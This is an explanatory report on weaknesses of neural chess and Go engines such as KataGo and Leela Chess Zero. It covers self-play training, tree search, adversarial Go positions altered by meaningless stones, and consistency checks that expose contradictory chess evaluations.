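# Blind spots of neural chess and Go engines beyond the cyclic-group exploit

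## How AlphaZero-style engines choose moves, and what counts as a blind spot

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with an estimate of who is winning. Chess engines overtook the best human players around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and have kept improving. Go engines did not reach that level until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one. A Go player can have more than 360 legal moves, too many for the kind of search that had worked in chess.

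*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which uses a single method to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours of training. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that the program won 155 and lost six of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion.

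An AlphaZero-style engine is a program that learns a game by playing itself and chooses moves with a tree search guided by a neural network. Such engines play far above human level but misjudge some positions that an amateur can read.

### The engines

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or trained network, so most outside work on its weaknesses uses programs that others built to the same design.

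Leela Zero is an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. Volunteers supplied the computing power to train it because its developers estimated that recomputing DeepMind's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained Facebook's ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors, and an early prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

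KataGo is the strongest open-source Go engine and the one researchers attack most often. Its developer, Wu (2020), reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 processors, with about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Part of the saving came from using game-specific knowledge that AlphaZero avoided, such as extra input features for Go.

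In chess, the open counterpart is Leela Chess Zero, a separate project from Leela Zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new network design added over 100 points to the engine's Elo rating (the standard scale of playing strength) and helped it win several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish, which most people still consider the strongest chess engine.

These are different systems, and each exists in many versions. A failure in one KataGo network is evidence about that network at the search budget tested. Finding out whether Leela Chess Zero or a later version of KataGo fails the same way requires another experiment.

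### Learning by self-play

At the centre of the method is one neural network with two outputs. For a position s it computes

(p, v) = f(s).

The policy p assigns a probability to each legal move, as a first guess at which moves are worth searching. People also call it the prior, because it comes before any search. The value v is a number that estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

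Training begins with random parameters, so both outputs are worthless at first. The program then plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a search, of 800 simulations in AlphaZero's case, and picks a move in proportion to how often the search went through it. When the game ends there is a result z, and for each position there is a record π of how the search divided its attention among the moves. The training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

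(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result, the logarithmic term pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which produces better examples for the network to copy. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go.

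Two properties of the training loop are relevant to the failures. The first is that the value output has little to learn from. A game of Go can last hundreds of moves but yields a single result, so when one corner decides a loss, the result doesn't show that the corner was responsible. Wu reduced this problem in KataGo by also training the network to predict who will own each point at the end of the game.

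The other is that the training positions come from games between two copies of the same program. If neither copy ever steers towards some configuration, the training data contains few or no examples of it, and the configuration is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. Developers add randomness to self-play, which widens the range of positions somewhat but does not supply an opponent that plays differently. KataGo, for instance, mixes the policy at the start of a full search with one quarter random noise, so that it occasionally tries an unlikely move.

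### How the search picks a move

The engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree and uses its value to update the running average of every move on the path. Papers measure the amount of search in simulations, playouts, rollouts or nodes; this report calls them all "visits". When the search reaches its limit, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

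Everything turns on how a simulation chooses its path. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, where

score = average value + c × prior × √(parent visits) / (1 + move visits).

The average value favours moves that have gone well so far. The other part is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. The square root makes the bonus grow slowly for a move that the search keeps passing over. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. Wu used 1.1 for KataGo, and Tian and colleagues used 1.5 for ELF OpenGo. In the version of AlphaZero (AZ in DeepMind's papers) studied in *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), c rises gradually during the search.

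Suppose c = 1.5 and a position has 50 visits. The network gives the best move a prior of 0.001, and the search has not tried it, so its bonus is 1.5 × 0.001 × √50 / 1, or about 0.011. The network's favourite move has a prior of 0.6, has received 40 of the 50 visits and has an average value of +0.30, so its bonus is about 0.155 and its score about 0.455. The search ends without trying the best move.

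The bonus for the neglected move grows slowly with more search, from 0.06 at 1,600 visits, the setting in most of Tian and colleagues' tests, to 0.15 at 10,000. Whether that is enough to get the move tried depends on the value the program assigns to a move that has no average yet. Zahavy and colleagues' AZ assigns 0, so if the favourite still averages +0.30, the neglected move isn't tried until somewhat past 40,000 visits. (When the moves already tried are all losing, 0 is higher than their negative averages, so the search favours untried moves.) KataGo starts an untried move below its parent's average, by up to 0.2. With Wu's constants, and a favourite that averages about the same as the parent, a move with a prior of 0.001 is first tried at around 33,000 visits.

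Wu noticed in informal tests that the search could try a good move because of random noise, give it a low first evaluation, and then stop exploring it. That first visit also halves the move's bonus. In training, KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to any root move that has been visited at least once.

An engine can go wrong in at least two ways. The policy can give the right move so little weight that the search does not reach it in time, or the value estimate can misjudge the positions that follow. To tell which happened, one can play the move for the engine and let it evaluate the result. If the evaluation jumps, the policy was the problem. If it stays wrong, the value estimate is at least partly at fault, and a larger search budget helps only once the search gets deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

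Silver and colleagues argued that averaging should cope with bad evaluations because a neural network's errors are scattered and tend to cancel over a large subtree. This is plausible when some errors are too high and others too low. But if the network overrates a doomed group of stones in every position where the group appears, averaging does not remove the error.

Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best reply and cuts off lines that cannot affect the outcome. It passes up the value of the best line it can find for both sides rather than an average, so one bad evaluation can reach the root. Under the 2017 match conditions, it examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, and scored them with features that human experts had designed. Stockfish has since added a neural network to its evaluation, as Zahavy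 and colleagues note, so the contrast today lies mostly in the search. Leela Chess Zero's developers acknowledge on the project's wiki that their engine misses relatively shallow tactics for its level, and they attribute this to how it searches.

### The rules that matter

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, with black first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. Much of the fighting depends on counting liberties. If two opposing groups surround each other and neither can escape, the one that runs out of liberties first usually dies.

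A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules that computer programs commonly use, each side then scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. The surrounded intersections are called its territory. White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second, and the half point rules out a tie. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

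Dead stones are scored differently in human and computer Go, which causes confusion. A group is "dead" if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones remain on the board. Human players agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo trains mostly on variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules, where scoring is automatic and requires no such agreement. Passing with dead enemy stones still in one's territory is normal between people but can be a blunder under those rules.

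In chess, the rules that matter concern draws. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. (In over-the-board play a player has to claim these draws; Silver and colleagues made them automatic.) A side with an extra rook may still only draw if the defender has a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break, or if winning would take too many moves without a capture or a pawn move. The input to AlphaZero's network includes the repetition count and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

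### What counts as a blind spot

All practical engines make mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a program like KataGo must have weak spots, because Go has around 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play. A blind spot is a group of positions with a describable feature in common that an otherwise strong engine repeatedly misjudges, so a collection of individual errors is little evidence of one.

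Real self-play training doesn't guarantee an engine without blind spots, but there was some reason to expect few of them. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a program that plays itself millions of times should find its own easy weaknesses and learn to correct them.

Whether an error counts as a blind spot also depends on who can tell that the engine is wrong. In a complicated middlegame, the only judge stronger than KataGo may be KataGo with more visits, and a disagreement between the two is an ordinary error in a hard position. People who would lose every normal game to the engine can check other errors by counting liberties, playing a forced sequence to its end, or confirming that a rook cannot enter a blocked position. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) builds a standard on this idea, calling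 an engine "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp. Zahavy and colleagues collected chess puzzles that humans can solve but that are difficult for engines. Checking a solution is easy once someone has shown it, but finding one may take a strong player.

A description of any error should also state the search budget. With a single visit, an engine plays directly from its network, which makes AlphaZero about 1,000 Elo points weaker at chess. At that gap, the weaker side would expect to score roughly one point in 300 games. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked played at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and far above any human at 4,096 visits. A mistake that disappears after a hundred visits is real, but it is more a flaw in the network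 than in the engine people play against, which uses search.

The best-known blind spot is the cyclic-group exploit in Go, which Wang and colleagues found by training an opponent against KataGo. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, over a hundred moves or more. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays near 100 per cent, often until a move before the capture. In the game that the researchers analysed in detail, a person who had played for a few months might have found the move that saved the ring. The attack won more than 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues found that variants of it still beat later networks whose training included such positions.

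That exploit came from an opponent that had to play a whole game by the rules. Much other evidence comes from adversarial positions, which are single positions that a researcher found by search or built to make the engine err. Built positions help researchers find causes, because they can move a stone and see what changes. But such positions may never occur in play, and Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could choose the other side's moves would have simpler ways to win, such as making it resign. The error rate on a set of built positions is also a poor guide to how often the engine errs in ordinary games.

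An adversarial policy, the kind of trained opponent that Wang and colleagues used, has to bring about the bad position during a game in which the engine is free to avoid it. Theirs could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training and play it could also query KataGo's network on any position. Researchers can show that such an opponent exploits a particular weakness, and is not just a better player, by having it play someone else. Wang and colleagues' attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and to the researchers' knowledge none of them had exploited the weakness.

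## Go positions altered by one or two meaningless stones

Late in a game of Go, much of the board is settled, and a stone placed deep inside secure territory usually only wastes a turn. If each side wastes one turn this way, the player to move, the best move and each side's chances stay the same. A person would ignore the two extra stones. Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Go engines also ignore them in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022).

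The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. The methods for finding such changes do not carry over to Go. Every change to a board is visible, and a stone is either there or not, so an attacker cannot adjust the input by small amounts in the most damaging direction.

Go players already knew that engines make mistakes with ladders and very long chains of stones in ordinary positions. Lan and colleagues instead looked for positions that an engine handles correctly until irrelevant stones are added.

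### The three conditions and the examiner

An altered position counts as adversarial if it meets three conditions:

1. It differs from the original by only one or two stones.
2. It is semantically equivalent to the original, and a much weaker player can confirm this.
3. The engine under attack (the target) gets the original right and the altered version wrong, and the weaker player can confirm that too.

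The weaker this player is, the plainer the error has to be, and the harder it is to find one.

The researchers alter a position by adding two moves to the end of the game record, one for each side, so the same player is still to move. In the one-stone version, one of the two moves is a pass.

A stronger engine stands in for the true value of each position. Lan and colleagues call it the examiner, and they used KataGo's 40-block network (a block is a group of layers) with 800 visits. Values in their paper run from 0 to 1 and estimate the chance that the player to move will win. Write s for the original position, s′ for the altered one, V for the examiner's value and v for the target's. The two positions count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

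|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.

The examiner is also a KataGo network, so the extra stones may mislead it as well. To guard against this, the method takes the examiner's best move in the original, a*, plays it on the altered board and has the examiner evaluate the result. The opponent is then to move, so the value has to be turned round, and the corrected estimate is

max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*) ).

With this hint the method can find errors even when the examiner and the target are the same engine.

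Each added stone also has to be meaningless by itself. It passes this test if adding it and skipping the opponent's reply changes the examiner's value by no more than 0.1. Without this test, a useful black stone and an equally useful white one could cancel out and pass as a harmless pair. Because the test uses the chance of winning and not the score, a stone that gains a few points in a lopsided game still passes. The stone must also lie in territory that KataGo's ownership prediction assigns to one side with a strength of at least 0.8, where 1 is certainty.

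The researchers looked for two kinds of error. A *value attack* succeeds if the target's value is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board but differs by at least 0.5 on the altered one. Stricter experiments raised the second threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Under the lower threshold, an attack could succeed if the target estimated a player's chances on the altered board at 0.4 and the examiner estimated them at 0.9.

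A *policy attack* concerns the move the target recommends. If the target uses search, this is the move it chooses after searching, so "policy" here is broader than the network's prior. The examiner must judge that the target's move in the original position lowers winning chances by at most 0.15, and that its move on the altered board lowers them by at least 0.5, or 0.7 in the stricter version. To make the error easier for a person to check, the original move must also still be good on the altered board, and the new move must have been bad on the original one.

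### Searching a whole game

An attack on a game succeeds if it finds one adversarial position anywhere in the game. On average, there were about 600,000 altered positions per game, even after the researchers excluded useful stones and positions where the examiner's network and its search disagreed by more than 0.1.

Checking every legal move in every position with the examiner would be very slow. A game has around 300 positions with about 150 legal moves each, so at 800 visits per move, finding the meaningless stones would take about 36 million network evaluations. The method saves time in two ways.

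The search starts at the end of the game and works backwards. If a stone would still gain something at move 200, it would very probably have gained something at move 199 too, when the board was a little more open. So once the examiner has found a stone useful, the search can skip it in earlier positions. Lan and colleagues prove that this shortcut is sound if the order of moves doesn't affect the position, the move played was the best one with or without the extra stone, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. These conditions hold in most Go positions but not all.

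The larger saving is a filter that spares calls to the examiner. In a value attack with a threshold of 0.5, the target's value must be at least 0.5 away from V(s′), while V(s′) can be at most 0.1 away from V(s). It follows that

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The examiner has already evaluated s, so this check takes only one evaluation by the target. Suppose the examiner gives the original 0.9 and the target gives the altered board 0.6. The examiner's value for the altered board can be at most 1.0, so the target's error can be at most 0.4, and the method discards the position. If the target had given 0.3, the gap from the examiner's value for the original would be 0.6, and the examiner would have to evaluate the altered board too.

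The filter removed more than 99 per cent of the altered positions. A value attack on KataGo's network without search took an average of 6,152 evaluations by the target but only 68 by the examiner, which made it about 80 times as fast as brute force.

### A capture that KataGo misses

The paper's first example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black is to move, and KataGo with 50 visits correctly plays E1, on the bottom edge, which kills a group of white stones. (Letters give the column and numbers the row, counted from the bottom.)

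The researchers then add one stone at B19, on the top edge, and one at P1, on the bottom edge ten columns from E1. E1 still kills the white group, but with the same 50 visits, KataGo now plays E11, which saves four black stones and gives up much more territory than it keeps. Amateurs can see that this move is wrong, and it probably loses the game.

The immediate cause is that the network gives E1 such a low prior on the altered board that 50 visits are too few for the search to find out how good the move is. If the game record shows White's stone at E3 as the latest move, in place of the two added stones, KataGo's network picks E1 without any search. The stones on the board are the same in both cases, and only their recorded order differs.

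### The networks without search

Lan and colleagues attacked four engines, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Two of the researchers had helped to develop CGI. KataGo was by far the strongest and won more than 99 per cent of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits. The 99 test games came from AlphaGo Zero's self-play, its matches against an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments.

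The table shows the percentage of games in which the attack found at least one error of 0.5 or more. The attack tried two stones only where one had failed, so the two-stone columns also include the successes with one stone.

| Engine, no search | Value, one stone | Value, up to two | Move, one stone | Move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 | 100 | 70 | 92 |
| Leela Zero | 90 | 98 | 92 | 97 |
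| ELF OpenGo | 92 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| CGI | 100 | 100 | 87 | 96 |

With the threshold at 0.7, two stones still caused KataGo to make a value error in 94 per cent of games and a bad move in 82 per cent. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.9, roughly the swing from a certain win to a certain loss, they still found value errors in 62 per cent of games and bad moves in 48 per cent.

A game counts toward these percentages if even one altered position among hundreds of thousands fools the engine. The number of positions tried before an engine fails is a better measure of how common the errors are. CGI's value output failed after about 40 altered positions on average, so such errors must be fairly common. KataGo's choice of move failed after about 128,000, compared with 16,000 or 17,000 for the other three engines.

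By this measure, KataGo's moves were the hardest to disturb, which fits its playing strength. Its values were easier to disturb than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which are much weaker players. Lan and colleagues also conclude that moves are generally harder to attack than values. Their figures support this for KataGo and CGI, but at the 0.7 threshold, attacks on the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were slightly more successful than attacks on their values.

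The comparison between engines could favor KataGo, because KataGo was also the examiner. An error that KataGo makes both with and without search goes undetected when KataGo is the target. When another engine is the target, the same error by the examiner can count against an engine that was right.

The attacks' success depended somewhat on the kind of game. They worked on professional games, engine games and an added set of amateur games from the online platform FOX. They did worst on AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, all 60 of which it won. Lan and colleagues guessed that one-sided games are easier for a network to evaluate, and tested this by pairing a strong KataGo with a weaker version at various search budgets. When the weaker side had only five visits, one-stone policy attacks failed in all 20 games. The success rate rose as the weaker side's budget grew and the games became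 closer. Part of this follows from the definition of success, since one bad move rarely changes the winning chances by 0.7 when one side is far ahead.

### What 50 visits change

Attacking an engine that searches is far more expensive, so the researchers did it only with KataGo, on the 19 self-play games of AlphaGo Zero and with a threshold of 0.5. These are the percentages of games in which they succeeded:

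| KataGo's visits | Value, one stone | Value, up to two | Move, one stone | Move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 5 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

At 50 visits, adding one or two meaningless stones produced a wrong value in 58 per cent of games and a losing move in 68 per cent. Lan and colleagues' abstract gives 58 per cent as the figure for losing moves, which does not match their results.

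The 68 per cent is 13 of only 19 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 85 per cent. The trend as search increases is clearer than any single figure. One stone was enough to cause a bad move in 16 of the 19 games without search and in only four at 50 visits.

A little search made the choice of move worse. With one added stone, the attack's success rate rose from 84 per cent at one visit to 100 per cent at five. The paper does not explain the rise. A plausible reason is that the move depends only on the policy output at one visit, while the value output starts to influence it at five, and KataGo's value output was easier to mislead than its policy output.

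The errors also became rarer within each game. Without search, the policy attack needed about 18,000 altered positions per game and succeeded every time. At 50 visits it tried about 90,000 per game and succeeded in 13 of 19, or very roughly one bad move per 130,000 positions. It also needed almost 42,000 examiner calls per game, or more than 30 million network evaluations, which helps to explain why the table stops at 50 visits.

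Fifty visits is a small search budget. Lan and colleagues defend it by pointing out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, plays at a superhuman level with 50, but MuZero is a different system. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked reaches superhuman play at 128 visits, and KataGo's example configuration, *gtp_example.cfg*, sets 500. Lan and colleagues show one bad move by an engine with 100 visits but report no success rates above 50 visits. The drop in success rate between 25 and 50 visits suggests that a few hundred would remove most of these errors, though nobody has measured this.

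### Can people confirm the errors?

Lan and colleagues wanted to find out whether these errors were more obvious than ordinary mistakes in hard positions. They drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs, a decent club player ranked 2 kyu and two stronger players ranked 3 dan and 5 dan.

The players first judged whether the added stones were meaningless. They quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases, and they accepted the rest after longer discussion. In one of the difficult cases, the added stone captured an enemy stone, but the gain was too small to affect who would win.

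The players then compared the engine's new move with its original choice. They could confirm every error when the engine played without search, but only 70 per cent when it searched. Search removes the moves that lose at once, and the remaining errors take longer to read out. In the example with 100 visits, the engine fails to save a group, and the amateurs had trouble establishing that the group would die.

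So the 68 per cent at 50 visits is probably too high as a count of mistakes an amateur can recognise. If the 70 per cent applied evenly to those 13 games, about nine would remain. The players were also checking a move they had been shown, which is easier than finding it. In the abstract, the 90 per cent is the share of examples with an obviously inferior move, but in the body of the paper it is the share of alterations that the players quickly recognised as meaningless.

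Another experiment used NoGo, which is played on a Go board, but captures are illegal and the player who runs out of legal moves loses. NoGo has no human experts, so the researchers used a program instead of a human as the weaker player. The program ran an older form of Monte Carlo tree search, without a neural network, at 1,000 visits. The target was an AlphaZero-style network playing without search, which had beaten this program in 1,000 out of 1,000 games. Because NoGo has no territory, the researchers could add stones anywhere.

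In ten of 20 self-play games on a 9 by 9 board, the attack found a losing move that the weaker program could recognize as losing. Each game had only about 10,000 altered positions, far fewer than in Go. This is perhaps the cleanest result in the paper, because the weaker program never beat the network yet correctly judged moves that the network got wrong. The result applies to the network without search.

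### Reliance on the last move

Lan and colleagues concluded from their examples that many policy attacks work because the networks depend too heavily on the last move played. This was the case at E1, where changing the apparent order of moves alone brought the capture back.

A network can depend on the order of moves because its input contains more than the current board. AlphaGo Zero's network receives the stones as they stood after each of the latest eight moves, and other engines use similar records. A little of this history is needed to apply the rules, such as the ban on repetitions, but its main benefit is better prediction. A reply in Hoffmann's *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, a 2025 thread on a chess-programming forum, quotes Wu's explanation that in self-play a search much stronger than the network alone chose every earlier move. The recent moves are therefore evidence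 about what a strong player thought important.

Wu illustrates this with a corridor that has a good lever at one end and a bad lever at the other. A player starts between them, and wasted steps carry a small penalty. Suppose a search can identify the good lever but the network cannot. Given only the player's current tile, the network has no basis for favoring left or right. If its input also shows that the search just stepped left, it should favor continuing left. Networks trained on self-play learn to do this, which makes the search more efficient by discouraging lines in which a player undoes their own last move.

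The habit goes wrong when the earlier moves were not good. In the altered game record, Black could have captured the white group at E1 but apparently chose to play in settled territory instead. If a strong search had really chosen that move, it would be good evidence that E1 was not worth playing. Wang and colleagues object to the experiment because the history implies that KataGo *chose* a seemingly poor move on its previous turn, which makes the input unrealistic.

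The objection is fair when judging whether an opponent could exploit KataGo in a game, but weaker when judging what the network has learned. A person can look at a board and see that a group can be captured without knowing how the stones got there. Lan and colleagues tested for that ability, and the network's output depended on information that has no bearing on the capture.

KataGo has an option in *gtp_example.cfg* that limits the effect of "bad or bogus move sequences" on its predictions. It is on by default for analysis and off when KataGo plays. According to the file, it should be on if KataGo has to play from positions reached by moves it did not choose, as in these experiments. Running the attack again with the option on would show how many of the errors come from the move history.

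Missing move history can also cause errors. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes a chess position in which an early Leela Chess Zero network, with about 2,000 visits, pushed a pawn and allowed a bishop to pin and win its queen. Cooke's program had supplied only the current board. When a standard chess interface also supplied the earlier moves, the same engine detected the pin and castled. This is one position and a very old network, but it shows that the sensitivity is not limited to Go or to added stones.

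Lan and colleagues tried a simple remedy. For a position s they construct a second record, s̄, with the same stones but with two earlier moves placed last. If the new order is legal, they average the two policies:

p_robust(move) = ½ [ p(move | s) + p(move | s̄) ].

Averaging over the two records lets a move recover part of its weight when one record gives it a low prior only because of what seems to have come just before it. On the 19 self-play games, averaging cut the success rate of one-stone policy attacks against KataGo's network from 84 to 58 per cent, and of attacks with up to two stones from 100 to 89 per cent. Both kinds of attack succeed more often against KataGo with 25 visits, although it uses 25 network evaluations and averaging uses two.

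The remedy still leaves 17 of the 19 games with at least one bad move. Averaging two move orders only dilutes the effect of the last move, so that effect may still cause some of these errors. The researchers didn't test the remedy against value attacks, so it is unclear how much the last move contributes to wrong values.

A good part of the bad moves occur in positions that follow a pointless move. These failures make up a blind spot in the sense of a kind of position that can be described. Lan and colleagues' method also finds the remaining errors, but they do not explain what those positions have in common.

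### Disagreement between policy and value

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general cause for both these errors and Wang and colleagues' exploit. AlphaZero's training rewards an accurate policy and an accurate value separately, but doesn't require the two to agree. A network can therefore recommend a winning move while its value output predicts a loss.

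Researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs on tic-tac-toe, a 4 by 4 version of it, and Connect Four. The correct result of every position in these games is known, so errors can be identified without a stronger engine. In tic-tac-toe, the program soon played perfectly, yet its value output was badly wrong in many positions, sometimes with near certainty. The worst errors were in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. These errors didn't show in its play because search compensated for them.

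Grupen and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. First, the program sometimes chose its moves by looking one step ahead with the value output, which penalised disagreement between the value output and the policy. Second, the program generated rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of each training position and added to the training data the copy whose value output differed most from that of the original. Together the changes reduced the value error on unfamiliar positions by up to half.

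This supports part of the explanation by showing that a program can play well even if its value estimates are poor for positions unlike those it usually encounters, such as boards with meaningless stones. But Grupen and colleagues did not test Go, and their link to the Go failures is a conjecture. Their account also doesn't predict that reordering the game record would repair a move, as it did at E1. The second change to the training could be tried in Go by using a board with two meaningless stones as one more equivalent copy. Lan and colleagues propose training on their examples but did not try it.

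### From altered boards to real games

Lan and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they can identify bad positions but cannot steer an engine into them. They suggest training an opponent to do so, and they do not accept the first version of Wang and colleagues' attack as a solution, because it won through a scoring rule. Even the one-stone attack requires the side that adds no stone to pass, and an opponent can waste its own turn but cannot make KataGo waste one.

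Using an engine as judge is less of a concern for the errors that amateurs confirmed than for the remaining 30 per cent. Researchers can avoid relying on an engine where exact answers exist. *Analysing KataGo* (2024), for example, uses a solver for Go endgames. In chess, researchers can instead compare positions that are equivalent under the rules.

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer KataGo networks. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) cites it as related work but deals with single-player problems. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, but used trained opponents rather than added stones. The KataGo training site reported in September 2026 that the project was training transformers, a different network design from the one that Lan and colleagues attacked. Their success rates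 are for networks from 2022, and it is unknown whether a current KataGo would still miss the capture at E1.

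## Equivalent chess positions that get different evaluations

In chess, the rules are sometimes enough to show that two positions are equivalent, whereas Lan and colleagues needed a stronger engine and a panel of amateurs to show this for Go boards. If White and Black exchange set-ups and the other player is to move, only the names of the sides change, so we can tell that both positions should get the same evaluation without knowing who is winning. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied rules of this kind to Leela Chess Zero and found pairs of positions that the engine should have evaluated alike but did not.

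### Two answers that cannot both be right

Even when nobody can grade Leela's evaluation of a middlegame, two evaluations can contradict each other. Let x and x′ be positions with the same true value y, which is unknown, and let f be the engine's evaluation. Then

|f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − y| ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)|.

If an engine evaluates two equivalent positions at 0.6 and 0.1, its two errors add up to at least 0.5, whatever the positions' true value is, so at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more. We can't tell from the comparison which one, and both may be wrong.

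Fluri and colleagues generalize this. A person verifies that some inputs satisfy a relation P, which implies that the correct answers satisfy a relation Q. If the engine's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. In the example, P is "these positions are equivalent" and Q is "these values are equal". Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance.

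Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because an engine can misjudge a position and its mirror image by the same amount. A large gap between the two evaluations shows that the engine's forecast depended on something with no bearing on the game, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how bad the mistake is. Under perfect play every chess position is worth −1, 0 or 1, so an evaluation of 0.5 always misses the exact result by at least 0.5, though it can be a sensible forecast.

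### The four checks

The forced-move check uses positions with a single legal move, for instance when a king in check can escape only by moving to one particular square. The player has no choice, so the position is worth the same before and after the move. Leela scores every position from the perspective of the player to move, so 0.3 before the move should become −0.3 after it, and the researchers allow for this change of sign.

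In the recommended-move check, Fluri and colleagues play the move that the engine considers best. An evaluation estimates the result if both sides play well, so the best move should hardly change it. Some drift is unavoidable, because an evaluation that starts at 0.3 must rise by 0.7 if the game ends in a win. With N half-moves (single-player turns) left, the drift is on the order of 1/N per half-move, or about 0.02 if 50 remain. Changes that small do not count as failures.

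Colour mirroring is the exchange of set-ups described above. Each piece changes colour, stays on its file and moves to the mirrored rank, the players swap castling rights, and the other player is to move. For any position, the result is equivalent to the original.

Pawns move in one direction, and castling depends on where the king and rook started, so rotating or reflecting a chess position can change its value. Without pawns or castling rights, the rules are the same in every direction. Such a position can be rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected across four axes, which gives up to seven other versions with the same value.

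All four checks compare evaluations, not moves. In *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, the researchers explain that moves would be a poor basis for comparison because two engines with completely different evaluations of a position can choose the same move, and a tiny change in evaluation can switch an engine between two equally good moves.

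### How often Leela failed

Fluri and colleagues used version 0.29 of the engine with network T807785. They allowed 400 visits per evaluation and ran the search on a single thread, with several speed-ups turned off, so that the same position would get the same evaluation each time. Otherwise, random variation could have been mistaken for inconsistency. The experiments took 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over eight.

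For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games in the Caissabase database. The rotation and reflection checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 boards at random. Each board had eight pieces, the same four for each side. Complete tables of perfect play stop at seven pieces, so nobody could look up which of two conflicting evaluations was wrong.

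The table shows the number of positions in which two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the researchers' rounded percentages. For example, 0.09 per cent of 200,000 transformed boards is about 180.

| Check | Positions | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
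| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 12,200 | 1,200 | 180 | 40 |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 10,400 | 800 | 120 | 40 |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 40 | fewer than 40 |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 | 280 | 40 | fewer than 40 | 0 |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. To turn Leela's evaluation q into a chance of winning, the researchers also use its estimate d of the chance of a draw:

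chance of winning = ½ (q + 1 − d).

If the estimated probability of a draw stays the same, a 0.5 difference in evaluation changes the engine's estimated chance of winning by 25 percentage points. In the examples shown, rotating or mirroring a position changed that estimate by up to 69 points.

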